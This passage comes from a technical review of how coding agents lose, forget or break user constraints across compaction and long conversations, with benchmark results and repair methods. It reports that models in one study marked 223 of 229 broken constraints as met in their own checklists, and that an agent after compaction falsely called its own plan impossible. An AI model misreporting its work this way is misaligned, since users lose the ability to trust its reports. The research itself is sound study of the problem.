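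For gpt-oss-120b with Pi's prompt in the tool-use setting, the three rates were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{60.7 - 46.1}{98.4 - 46.1} \approx 0.28$$

Most of the 72% shortfall from the upper bound was there before compaction. With the full history, constraint included and nothing summarised, compliance was only 65.1%, or 0.36 on the same scale, because an instruction 100,000 tokens back had little effect on the model. Adding the constraint after the summary therefore worked much better than never compacting at all.

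### A separate list of constraints

The simplest remedy is to tell the summarising model to preserve every constraint. In the chat setting, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.

Wang and colleagues got much better results by keeping side constraints in a separate list instead of relying on the summary to preserve them. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message for side constraints as it arrives. It also sees the agent's previous reply, so it can interpret messages like "do that from now on", and the current list, so it can avoid duplicates. It writes each new constraint as one sentence with a short quotation from the user, and the scaffold adds it to the list. After compaction, the scaffold puts the whole list after the summary.

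The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints in all three settings, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The extra work took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history, because the small model processes only the user's messages and the replies just before them.

A list like this, which keeps the user's constraints outside the conversation, is called a ledger. A specification loop would need a somewhat different one. The small model is prompted to ignore one-off corrections and instructions that apply only to the current task, and "Skip the legal folder" could count as either. It is also prompted to judge whether an instruction would still apply if the user raised an unrelated topic several turns later, which was easy in the test because the constraints started with "For the rest of this session". The retention score also doesn't penalise false entries, such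 as a passing remark that the model mistakes for a rule.

The scaffold also only adds to the list. When the office manager changes the limit from 90 days to 60, a ledger for her specification would have to mark the old limit as withdrawn. Otherwise, the agent would receive two conflicting limits after every compaction, each with a quotation showing that she asked for it.

### Why benchmark scores hide the loss

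Salle and colleagues found that agents often do no worse on long tasks despite the information lost in compaction. They ran four models in OpenCode on three demanding tests: reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding programs from scratch and training small language models. They set compaction to start at lengths ranging from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lower limit, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run, compared with no more than two at the upper limit.

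Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on the paper-reproduction test when compaction started at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it started at 260,000 or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely needed compaction, so we can learn little from its results. No other method beat an ordinary summary by the model doing the task, not even saving the full history to a file that the agent could consult. With two runs per task and only a few tasks per test, small effects would have been hard to see.

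Summaries preserved the task's rules less well than the scores. When agents rebuilt a program, the first message set three rules: they could not copy the original, could not use the internet and had to write their own implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although OpenCode's prompt includes an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist. Part of the increase may have occurred because the GPT models, which dropped the most rules, compacted most often and so produced a larger share of the later summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

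Salle and colleagues attribute the contrast to what an agent can look up again. If a summary omits how much of the work is done, the agent can read its own files and run the program, but if it omits "no internet access", the agent cannot recover that rule from anything on disk. The score drops only slightly because the test checks whether the program works.

A study of 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions, found 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction. The next summary omitted or contradicted 19% of them according to one model, and 24.5% according to a second model that repeated the assessment.

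| Type of constraint | Example | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | "Warn the user when the disk is full" | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | "Pause for review between phases" | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | "Don't touch the login page" | 36.8% |

Summaries omitted instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they omitted descriptions of what to build. The office manager's exemption for the legal folder is a scope exclusion, the sort of requirement that compaction is most likely to remove. It remains at risk until the agent writes it into the specification file.

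Agents don't always break a rule that a summary has dropped. In the program-rebuilding test, they broke 0.6% of the rules missing from the latest summary and 0.3% of those it kept. In the real sessions, when a constraint became relevant again, agents violated 7 of 24 dropped constraints and 26 of 137 kept ones. Both differences could be due to chance. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's violations came before its first compaction, when it still had the full text. Losing an instruction had a much larger effect in the inbox experiment, perhaps because deleting the emails was the obvious next step once the instruction to wait was gone.

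### How small losses add up

Keeping 81% of constraints may sound acceptable, but a specification usually has many. If each of $n$ constraints survives a summary with probability $p$, and the losses are independent, the chance that all of them survive is $p^n$. For ten constraints:

$$0.81^{10} \approx 0.12$$

At least one constraint would be missing about seven times out of eight. The user would lose 1.9 constraints on average and would probably not know which ones.

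The 12% figure assumes that each constraint is lost independently, which is a strong assumption. If some summaries drop many constraints while others drop none, all ten will survive more often than that, even though the average loss is the same. The probability also varies by type of constraint, so a list made up mostly of exclusions would lose more.

Applying the same loss rate to two successive summaries gives $0.81^{20}$, or about 1.5%, but the evidence suggests that this is too low. In the program-rebuilding test, the first summary contained 69% of the rules. If every later summary had kept each remaining rule with the same probability, the tenth would have contained under 3%, but it contained 36%. A rule that makes it into one summary seems much more likely to make it into the next, so a requirement is most likely to be lost in the first compaction after the user states it.

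### Reconciling 17% and 81%

The two studies seem to disagree about how much compaction preserves, but much of the gap comes from the models. Wang and colleagues mostly tested small models and simple deletion methods, while the SWE-chat sessions came from Claude Code. Salle and colleagues found that, with the same scaffold, prompt and rules, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83% of the rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9%.

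Another difference is that the CONPACT constraints were unrelated to the task, whereas more than a third of those in the real sessions described features to build, which almost any summary of the work would mention. Retention in the real sessions was about 64% for process instructions and scope exclusions, which are closer to side constraints.

The real sessions also gave constraints a better chance of surviving summarisation. CONPACT places the constraint at the start of a long history, where it is least likely to survive. Real users state requirements throughout a session, and the agent may repeat them as it works. The judge in the real sessions also counted a constraint as kept if the summary "clearly implies" it, while the CONPACT judge required a stated instruction.

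The figures from real sessions are the better guide for a current coding agent. The lower figures are a warning about small models, which people often use for summaries to save money. When Salle and colleagues had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on the paper-reproduction test fell from 0.59 to 0.43, though Claude Opus 4.6's score was unaffected.

### Keeping the original words

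A summary can also add something false. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, November 2026), a comparison of compaction methods, examines one such session. A user had asked an agent running on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B to keep stray line breaks and spaces out of text copied from a terminal. The agent worked out that it could intercept the terminal's copy function. After compaction, which came before it had written any code, it told the user that this was impossible.

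Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before that point, changing only the compaction method. They counted how often the agent went on to build the solution it had chosen.

| Method | User's messages | Agent's own visible text | Runs that kept to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi's default summary | Reworded | Reworded | 13 of 35 |
| pi-vcc | First request only, cut short | Latest stretch only | 12 of 35 |
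| transparent-compact-pi | All, word for word | All, word for word | 24 of 35 |
| No compaction | All | All | 15 of 15 |

The first three methods all removed the private reasoning in which the agent had made its decision. Woolford and Suzuki think that transparent-compact-pi did better because the agent could infer the plan from what it had said and done next. Pi's summary instead pointed away from the plan in 26 of 35 runs, flatly stating that the copy function could not be changed, and some agents then cited this as something they had confirmed themselves. With GPT-6.1 Terra, a newer hosted model, the agent kept to the plan in none of 20 runs after Pi's summary, but in 14 of 20 with a version of transparent-compact-pi that couldn't retrieve the earlier reasoning.

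This is a single case, and Woolford designed the winning method. The outcome was also the agent's own plan, not a constraint from the user. But a summary could damage a specification in the same way. If the user asks whether the script could also cover the design team's drive, and the summary records this as "the design drive is out of scope", the agent may add a limit that nobody chose to the specification.

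RECAP, a method from Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents*, also avoids rewording messages, and it waits for the next request before choosing which ones to include. While the agent works, the software records which earlier messages the model draws on, using the model's attention (internal weights that measure how strongly each part of the text influences the next words). It then selects past messages that were important before or that mention the same files and functions as the new request. It always includes every user message and the latest change to each file. Messages it leaves out stay available for the next request.

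RECAP roughly halved the history per call at similar quality on a test with feedback from a simulated user. On the coding tasks that Laban and colleagues split over several messages, it scored 19.8 points higher than the full history with one model and 41.2 points higher with another, which fits the earlier evidence that a model's old answers interfere with its later ones. Yang and colleagues tested only two fairly small open-weight models, and the method needs access to the model's attention, which companies that host models don't normally provide.

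Any scaffold can keep the user's messages word for word, which is the simplest part of both designs. In the tool-use histories that Wang and colleagues collected, users wrote only about nine messages per 100,000 tokens, so this would usually take little space. The scaffold should also keep the messages in order, so the agent can tell which of two conflicting messages came later.

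## Constraints that are remembered but not followed

Keeping the user's messages word for word lets the model read them but doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. The office manager's agent may have "skip the legal folder" in its context, repeat it correctly when she asks, and still write a script that archives her contracts. In the inbox experiment, some agents deleted emails even after the user had repeated her instruction to wait. This kind of failure becomes common when an agent has many constraints to meet at once, and better summaries can't prevent it.

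### Contradiction and drift

An agent that keeps a ledger of accepted constraints can go wrong in two ways. The ledger can contain a contradiction, meaning that no output could meet every constraint. Or the agent's output can drift, meaning that it breaks a constraint even though another output could meet them all.

Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, defines the two precisely enough for software to tell them apart. Let $L_t$ be the ledger after turn $t$ and $A_t$ the agent's answer in structured form, such as a list of who works on which day. (Earlier, $A_t$ stood for the constraints a message adds.) Let $\Phi(A_t)$ be the same answer written as a set of constraints, and let $\mathrm{SAT}(S)$ mean that at least one answer meets every constraint in $S$. Then:

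$$\text{contradiction:}\quad \neg\,\mathrm{SAT}(L_t)$$

$$\text{drift:}\quad \mathrm{SAT}(L_t)\ \wedge\ \neg\,\mathrm{SAT}(L_t \cup \Phi(A_t))$$

Suppose Ana, Bob and Cy each work one day from Monday to Wednesday, with one person per day.

| Turn | New constraint | Agent's answer (Mon, Tue, Wed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob can't work on Tuesday | Bob, Ana, Cy | Correct |
| 2 | Ana must work on Monday | Ana, Bob, Cy | Drift, since Ana, Cy, Bob would have worked |
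| 3 | Bob can't work on Wednesday | Any | Contradiction, since only Monday is left for Bob and Ana has it |

At turn 2, a program that only checked the ledger for contradictions would find none. It would also miss a constraint that was never recorded in the ledger, so Kawada scores answers against the user's actual constraints, $C_{1:t}$, and uses the ledger only to diagnose errors.

Kawada's ledger only grows, so it would treat the office manager's change from 90 days to 60 as a contradiction.

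### Repairing answers with a solver

Kawada's benchmark, DRIFT-BENCH, has 816 test problems about logic grids, schedules and seating plans. Each runs for four to ten turns and adds one to three constraints per turn. The proposed repair method, MUS-Repair, works as follows:

1. The model answers the user's latest message, with the ledger in its prompt.
2. A second model call extracts the new constraints, and the software adds them to the ledger without duplicates.
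3. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of constraints can be met, checks the ledger and then checks the answer against it. The software also checks that the answer is complete and in the right format.
4. If everything passes, the agent returns the answer.
5. If the ledger contains a contradiction, the solver finds a minimal unsatisfiable subset (the "MUS" in the name), a group of constraints that conflict but would stop conflicting if any one of them were removed. The model sees this group and tries again.
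6. If the ledger is fine but the answer violates it, the model gets a general notice of the conflict and tries again.
7. After two retries, the agent returns its latest answer even if it still fails.

In the work schedule, the subset at turn 3 would contain all three constraints. If the user had also said that Cy can't work on Monday, the subset would not include that constraint because it doesn't contribute to the conflict.

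The table gives the share of correct answers over all turns. The gain compares repair with the best of the other methods, which included asking the model to reason briefly first.

| Model | No ledger | Ledger only | Ledger and repair | Gain (points) | Remaining errors that were drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% | 25.2% | 30.0% | 1.8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 31.4% | 38.2% | 6.8 | 98.1% |
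| gpt-oss-20b | 51.8% | 53.7% | 68.7% | 15.0 | 99.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.1% | 50.0% | 62.7% | 8.7 | 99.9% |

A ledger without checking lowered accuracy for two of the four models. Kawada attributes this to the ledger taking up room in the prompt that the model needs for reasoning. The effect also varied widely between puzzles, which the averages don't show. With a ledger, Qwen3-32B gained 16 points on schedules and lost 12 on logic grids.

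Nearly all the failures are drift, partly because of the study's design. Every problem has a solution at every turn, so a contradiction can arise only when the model misreads a constraint, though real users do contradict themselves. The repair step also works less well on drift, because the warning doesn't identify which constraint the model broke. Qwen3-8B got the answer right 4% of the time after a drift warning, compared with 65.5% after a warning that the answer was incomplete. Kawada suggests checking the answer against each constraint in the ledger separately and listing the ones it violates.

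The model had the ledger in its prompt when it made the remaining errors, although Kawada describes them as forgetting. Drift here also includes breaking a constraint from the current turn, so some of these errors happened because the model couldn't solve the puzzle.

Even with repair, accuracy fell steeply between turn one and turn ten, from 93% to 40% for gpt-oss-120b and from 72% to 6% for Qwen3-8B. The benchmark never presents all the constraints at once, so its results can't separate the effect of a long conversation from that of a harder puzzle. By a rough calculation, the growing list of constraints could explain most of the fall. If a model meets each turn's new constraints 93% of the time, independently of the rest, it will meet all ten turns' constraints $0.93^{10} \approx 48\%$ of the time. The same calculation for Qwen3-8B gives 4%. Both are close to the measured figures, so the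 models may have been about as reliable on each constraint at the end as at the start.

### Proposals that break a brief the model can recite

An unrelated benchmark with almost the same name, DriftBench, tests research proposals instead of puzzles. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, wrote 38 research briefs, each with five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget limit or a minimum sample size, and a few forbidden approaches. Seven models wrote proposals under four conditions:

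- a single message with the brief
- six turns in which the user only says "Continue."
- six turns of pressure, with requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component"
- the same pressure, with two checkpoints at which the model goes back over the brief

After each of the first five turns, the software copied the conversation and asked the model to restate the brief in the copy, so the question and answer never appeared in the main conversation. Kruthof's "knows but violates" rate is the share of pressure runs in which the last restatement was at least 80% accurate but the final proposal didn't fully meet every hard constraint. The brief was still in the context, so "knows" means only that the model could find and repeat the constraints.

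Two models each judged all the final proposals written under pressure, with quite different results.

| Model | Rate with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Rate with GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

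These rates overstate the damage done by pressure. They count merely stretching a constraint as a failure, and with Opus as judge, 91% of the failures were of this kind. They also include failures that would have happened without pressure, since Flash-Lite's proposals already fell short in 42% of runs at the first turn, before any pressure.

The human ratings are easier to interpret. Raters found a clear violation in 2 of 26 proposals written from a single message and 15 of 41 written under pressure. So pressure makes models break constraints they can still recite, though in a minority of cases.

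A request to "add one more component" could also mean that the user is willing to relax the budget, so a careful agent would ask. In 282 cases where a proposal departed from a constraint, the model openly renegotiated the constraint in only two. Of 229 broken constraints that the models listed in their own final checklists, they marked 223 as met and flagged none as broken.

The office manager could run into the same problem by asking for a script that "frees up more space". The legal folder is an obvious place to find that space, so the agent might write a script that clears space there and still state in its closing summary that the script skips that folder.

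It is unclear how far the finding applies to code. In Kruthof's small pilot with ten coding briefs, Flash-Lite broke constraints in 16 of 20 runs under pressure, but also in 19 of 20 runs with a single message.

### Ninety constraints in one coding project

*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 100 projects, which average 7 turns and 91 constraint checks each. Some constraints come from an instruction file and others from the user's messages. Most concern how the agent works or how the code looks, such as backing up a file before changing it or writing exactly four comment lines in each file. Scripts check the simple constraints, and a judge agent checks the rest by inspecting the project and the record of the coding agent's actions. Both methods agreed with human checkers about 92% of the time.

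The best of the 11 models, GLM-5.2, met 80.4% of the constraints, so it missed about one in five. Misses add up across a list just as losses in a summary do. At 80% per constraint, an agent would meet all 13 only about 5% of the time if its failures were independent:

$$0.8^{13} \approx 0.05$$

GLM-5.2 did somewhat better than this, meeting every constraint in 12.7% of turns. Its failures may have been concentrated in certain turns, and early turns have fewer constraints. Nine of the 11 models met every constraint in less than 10% of turns.

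| Model | Constraints met, turns 1–2 | Constraints met, turns 9–10 | Perfect turns, 1–2 | Perfect turns, 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8% | 76.1% | 27.6% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 76.2% | 19.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 58.2% | 28.1% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 49.7% | 4.5% | 0% |

Agents were much better at building what the user asked for. Claude Opus 4.6 delivered 90% of the required functions, and 37% of its finished projects had all of them. A user who only tries out the program would therefore miss many of the broken constraints. But the benchmark is harder than ordinary use, because Wen and colleagues told the model that wrote the constraints to choose ones an agent would probably break if not told about them.

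Updated constraints were harder to follow than new ones. Wen and colleagues think the old version interferes with the new one. In the office manager's conversation, "90 days" stays in the transcript after she changes it to 60, and so does any code the agent wrote for 90. This is another reason to replace the old figure in a specification instead of adding a dated entry.

Over time, agents also kept following constraints in the instruction file better than those in chat messages. This comparison isn't quite fair, because the file's constraints never changed during a project. To test the effect of placement alone, Wen and colleagues moved the same constraints in 30 projects from the file to the system prompt (standing instructions sent before the conversation) or to the user's first message. Agents usually followed the constraints best when they were in the file.

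*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. Eleven of 13 agents scored higher on projects with requirements in documents than on projects where the user sent brief follow-up messages. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 on the first kind and 33 on the second, but only four projects were of the first kind. Both results favour keeping the specification in a file, although an agent can still fail to follow a correction from an earlier session that is saved in an instruction file.

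### Security requirements over several turns

A broken security requirement is especially hard for a user to notice, because the program appears to work. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) turned 792 single-message coding tasks into 2,376 three-message conversations. In each, the user either adds features step by step, revises an earlier request, or asks the model to reorganise its code. Each conversation ends with the same goal as the original task, so the same tests for correctness and security apply.

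The table gives the share of programs that were both correct and secure. Aider is a coding agent.

| System | One message | Adding features | Revising | Reorganising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.9% | 30.8% | 41.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.4% | 34.9% | 40.0% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5 in Aider | 53.0% | 25.7% | 38.8% | 43.0% |

In one task, the user wants a function that signs messages with a hashing algorithm of the caller's choice and rejects insecure algorithms. When the whole request came in one message, Qwen3-8B wrote the check correctly. In the three-message version, the user first asked for one fixed algorithm and then for a choice of algorithms. The last message repeated that the function must reject insecure algorithms, but the model's function accepted them. The requirement was in the message the model was answering, so the model can't have lost it.

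Much of the overall fall comes from ordinary bugs, since a program counts only if it is both correct and secure. But security also got worse. Of the working programs Claude Opus 4 wrote, 20% were insecure when the task came in one message, compared with 32% when the user added features over three messages.

The length of the conversation doesn't explain the fall. Rawal and colleagues tested this by replacing the first two messages with unrelated coding tasks. On the main subset of tasks, o4-mini scored 57% with a single message, 58% when the earlier messages were unrelated, and 39% when they were about the same program. This fits the evidence from split instructions, where a model's earlier answers to the same task interfered with its later ones. All these models are now old, and the size of the effect may have changed.

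### Whether drift levels off

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) argues that drift settles around a stable level rather than continuing to grow as a conversation gets longer, and that reminders can lower that level.

They measure drift as the difference between the model's probabilities for the next word and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard one that is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If $D_t$ is the divergence at turn $t$ (not the withdrawn constraints, as before), their model is

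$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

Here $g_t$ is a systematic push up or down that depends on the current divergence, $\eta_t$ is random variation and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder. Drift levels off if $g_t$ pushes high values down and low values up. To estimate the stable level $D^*$, Dongre and colleagues fit a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t, \qquad D^* = -\frac{a}{b}$$

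The test used a rewriting task in which the user's requests increasingly conflicted with three fixed constraints. For Llama-3.1-8B, $a = 29.2$ and $b = -1.43$, which gives a stable level of 20.4. Reminders lowered it to 17.6, but for the larger Llama-3.1-70B the estimate rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders.

A negative $b$ is weak evidence that anything pulls the model back. If divergence varied at random around a fixed average, a turn with unusually high divergence would tend to be followed by a lower one, and the fitted slope would be about −1. Most of the estimates are close to that. With reminders, the slope for Llama-3.1-8B was −2.44, which would mean that each deviation is followed by an opposite one 1.44 times as large. Drift would then grow instead of settling, so this estimate is probably noise from a conversation of only eight turns.

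Divergence from GPT-4.1 also doesn't measure whether a model follows the user's constraints. A model could diverge from GPT-4.1 while following every constraint, or break the same constraint at every turn while its divergence stays constant.

Still, experiments that measure compliance more directly also show drift levelling off. When Kruthof had each turn scored separately, Flash-Lite's adherence fell sharply at turn 2 and then barely changed. In MTAC-IFBench, the share of constraints that Claude Opus 4.6 met fell from 82% to 77% by turns 5–6 and stayed within one percentage point of that until the end. Rawal and colleagues extended 50 of their tasks to ten messages, and two of the three models did no worse with ten than with seven. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that changes in an agent's usual manner can appear early in a long coding session and persist without growing steadily.

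Unlike models that level off, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 met fewer constraints in each successive stage of MTAC-IFBench. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that adversarial pressure also made coding agents break their standing instructions more often, while the number of steps had a much less consistent effect.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different measures. Dongre and colleagues track an average, whereas Kawada counts an answer as correct only if it meets every constraint. As the user adds constraints, the chance of meeting all of them can keep falling even if compliance with each one holds steady. For Claude Opus 4.6, average compliance levelled off while the share of turns that met every constraint fell from 19.0% to 2.3%.

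On this view, an agent with only one constraint should rarely fail. A small test in *Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026) is consistent with that. Sato gave two current models a constraint, then another request, and checked whether their code still met the constraint. It did in all 23 trials with a clear result, including eight in which the user had asked for the code to be restructured. But an agent with a 12% failure rate per constraint would still pass all 23 trials about one time in 20, and it would meet all of 13 constraints less than one time in five.

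### Reminders and checks

Reminders help a little. In a second experiment by Dongre and colleagues, models played customers who had to stick to a goal. Repeating the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge's rating of their adherence to the goal from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. Kruthof's checkpoints lowered the "knows but violates" rate from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B but hardly changed it for Llama-3.3-70B.

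Rawal and colleagues tried adding a written security policy at different points in the conversations where users added features.

| Model | One message, no policy | Three messages, no policy | Policy in the last message | Policy in every message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 49.4% | 30.6% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 31.0% | 34.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.7% | 26.7% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 26.0% | 25.5% | 28.5% |

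No placement of the policy came close to undoing the loss. For three of the four models, repeating the policy in every message worked less well than stating it once at the end. In one case, o4-mini had already written a correct list of secure algorithms, but when the policy appeared again, the model replaced the working code with a version that crashed. So the best time for a reminder still seems to be when the user gives approval, just before the agent writes the code.

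Checking the result made a much bigger difference. On the main subset of tasks, Rawal and colleagues let Aider run the benchmark's own tests and revise its code when they failed. With o3 as the model, the share of correct and secure programs in the same type of conversation rose from 38% to 78% with one retry and 93% with up to three. This is close to a best case, because the agent saw the same tests used to score it. The office manager has no such tests, and the tests an agent writes for itself miss many faults.

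The check also can't rely on the model's opinion of its own work, since the models in Kruthof's experiment almost always judged their own work as passing. For "archive, never delete", ordinary software could run the script on a test folder and compare the files before and after, which would reveal the overwritten copy of budget.xlsx. The finished program may not show whether the agent followed a constraint on its conduct, such as waiting for approval before running the script. The scaffold would have to block the action until the user approves it, or check the record of what the agent did, as the judge agent does in MTAC-IFBench.

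## Writing code from the specification

Once the office manager approves the specification, the agent that questioned her can write the script in the same conversation, or the scaffold can give the job to a second agent in a new conversation. Her corrections affect the second agent's code only if they are included in what it receives.

### What the coding agent receives

In a clean handover, the coding agent gets the specification, the project's existing files and the tools to edit and run them. The scaffold leaves out the conversation, the rejected drafts and the first agent's reasoning, so that old answers can't interfere with the new code.

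The specification can serve as memory because it is usually a text file on disk. Compaction shortens the conversation but doesn't change files, so if a requirement is missing from the summary, the agent can still read the original wording in the file.

A file is useful only if the agent opens it at the right moment. An agent that reads the specification once at the start and then works for hours relies on whatever part of the file remains in its context. The scaffold can avoid this by reinserting the whole file after each compaction, which uses few tokens if the specification is short.

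### Probing a program before rebuilding it

*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of handover on a large scale, using the ProgramBench benchmark. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* credits ProgramBench to researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard. Each of its 200 tasks gives an agent documentation and a finished command-line program that it can run but not look inside. The agent must write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests, typically several hundred per program, compare the two.

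SpecFirst divides the work between two agents that run on the same model:

1. The first agent reads the documentation and probes the program. It tries extreme inputs, causes errors on purpose, combines options and compares the outputs of nearly identical inputs.
2. It writes what it has learned to a file called SPEC.md, under six headings: overview, flags (the program's options), input, output format, error patterns and edge cases.
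3. It stops when it judges the file complete, or after 1,000 turns or six hours.
4. The second agent receives the documentation, the program and SPEC.md, but none of the first agent's reasoning or tool output. It writes the code, and it can still run the original program to fill a gap in the specification.

In the baseline, one agent probes the program and writes the code in a single loop. Chen and colleagues show how this can go wrong using the example of gomplate, a tool that fills in text templates with data from other sources. Its functions come in named groups, such as one for maths and one for network addresses. An agent running GPT-5.5 saw the full list of groups on its fourth turn, but over the remaining 25 turns it didn't mention six of them in its reasoning or commands. The finished program had 17 groups and lacked those six, which caused 126 tests to fail.

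The agent may well have neglected the list rather than forgotten it, because a run of about 29 turns isn't long and the list could still have been in the context. Chen and colleagues present the failure as information lost over a long run, which better describes a second gomplate run. In that run, an agent on a smaller model read the correct definition of a function called Seq early on, then wrote the function wrongly at turn 57. It reworked the maths group five times over the next 140 turns and repeated the mistake each time without checking the documentation, so 25 of the 43 tests for Seq failed.

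SpecFirst raised the average share of tests passed for all four models.

| Model | Tests passed, single loop | Tests passed, SpecFirst | Relative gain | Cost per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | 21.3% | $2.56 → $3.79 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | 14.1% | $2.03 → $3.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.0% | 65.1% | 10.4% | $2.54 → $5.85 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | 6.9% | $0.35 → $0.53 |

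The headline gains of 6.9% to 21.3% are relative, and the absolute gains are between 2.7 and 7.2 percentage points. Choosing a better model mattered more. GPT-5.5 without a specification beat Qwen3.5-397B with one by 18 points and cost less. However, SpecFirst made near-complete programs more common. With GPT-5.5, the share of programs that passed at least 90% of their tests rose from 5.5% to 16.5%.

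Perfect rebuilds were very rare at the time, and GPT-5.5 produced only one in 200 without a specification. That figure is now out of date and doesn't show what current models can do.

Part of the improvement could come from spending 48% to 130% more than the baseline. Chen and colleagues reply that a larger budget would not have helped the baseline, because its agent stopped on its own in every run, well short of the 1,000-turn limit. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because an agent that stops too early might do better if the scaffold prompted it to keep testing, or if a second agent reviewed its code for the same money. They did not test either setup.

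Having a specification mattered more than its format. On 50 programs with GPT-5.4-mini, the pass rate was 55.9% with no specification, 60.7% when the agent chose its own structure, 61.7% with a formal template and 62.6% with the six headings. The differences between formats are small enough to be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues also traced 50 failed tests to their causes. In 26 of them, SPEC.md described the behaviour correctly and completely but the code didn't follow it, which is the problem described in the previous section. For example, a program would list a command in its help text and then reject it. In another 13, the description was too vague, such as a line saying that bad input causes an error but not giving the error code. SPEC.md left the behaviour out in five cases and got it wrong in two. Faults in the test environment caused the other four failures.

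### A program to probe is not a user

In these tests, the agent gets its specification by probing a finished program rather than from a user. The blogger nickcheng0921 (2026) objects in *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1* that the only development task this resembles is reverse engineering. Chen and colleagues answer that the program stands in for any reference the agent can query, including a human.

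That comparison holds for some work, such as replacing an old system that still runs, but it is much weaker for the office manager. An agent can query a program thousands of times and get consistent answers that are correct by definition, whereas she will answer perhaps five questions, may contradict herself, and hasn't decided everything yet. The experiment supports finding out what a program should do before writing it, but it can't show how well an agent would learn this from her.

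### Recovering a specification from a finished conversation

Many users never write a specification. They tell an agent what they want, correct the code as it appears and stop when it works, a practice known as vibe coding. In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) try to recover the specification afterwards. They test whether it is good enough by having a fresh agent rebuild the code change from it.

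A model reads the conversation and the finished code change, then writes a specification in two parts. The first explains the purpose of the change, the important design decisions and any "undiscoverable facts", such as thresholds and outside names that an agent couldn't work out from the project. The second is a checklist of required behaviour. The model is instructed to leave out code and file names unless they are essential, on the assumption that an agent can find ordinary details in the project.

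The fresh agent receives this text and the project as it was before the change, but neither the conversation nor the original code. It may have some additional help, because the prompt for writing specifications states that any changes to test files are already in place. Three checks then score the rebuilt code out of 6:

$$\text{score} = 3f + 2v + a$$

Here $f$ is the share of tests from the original session that pass. $v$ is the share of verification conditions that the code meets, where each condition is a yes-or-no question about its behaviour. $a$ is 1 if a model judges the rebuilt change equivalent to the original and 0 otherwise. A model writes the verification conditions from the conversation, the code and the developer's summary, without seeing the recovered specification. This avoids a weakness of REAgent, whose tests come from the specification they are supposed to check.

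In one session, a developer rewrote a tool that deletes leftover records when a customer's area of a shared system closes. The change ran to more than 100,000 characters, and the recovered specification to fewer than 10,000. The rebuild from it scored a perfect 6. For comparison, another agent worked from the summary the developer had written for reviewers. Its code failed both tests, met 3 of the 12 conditions and failed the overall comparison:

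$$3 \times 0 + 2 \times \tfrac{3}{12} + 0 = 0.5$$

The summary clearly stated the main idea, which was to look for records before deleting them, but it left out rules that a second programmer would need. For instance, the tool had to count failures to read a record separately from failures to delete one. It also had to skip a customer only if two lists were both empty, but the rebuilt version stopped if either was empty. The summary also didn't name a component that the project needed to compile, so the code never ran.

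Paltenghi and Chandra used 72 changes from real coding sessions at one company and got complete scores for 68.

| Text given to the fresh agent | Average length (characters) | Average score out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's summary | 2,129 | 4.23 |
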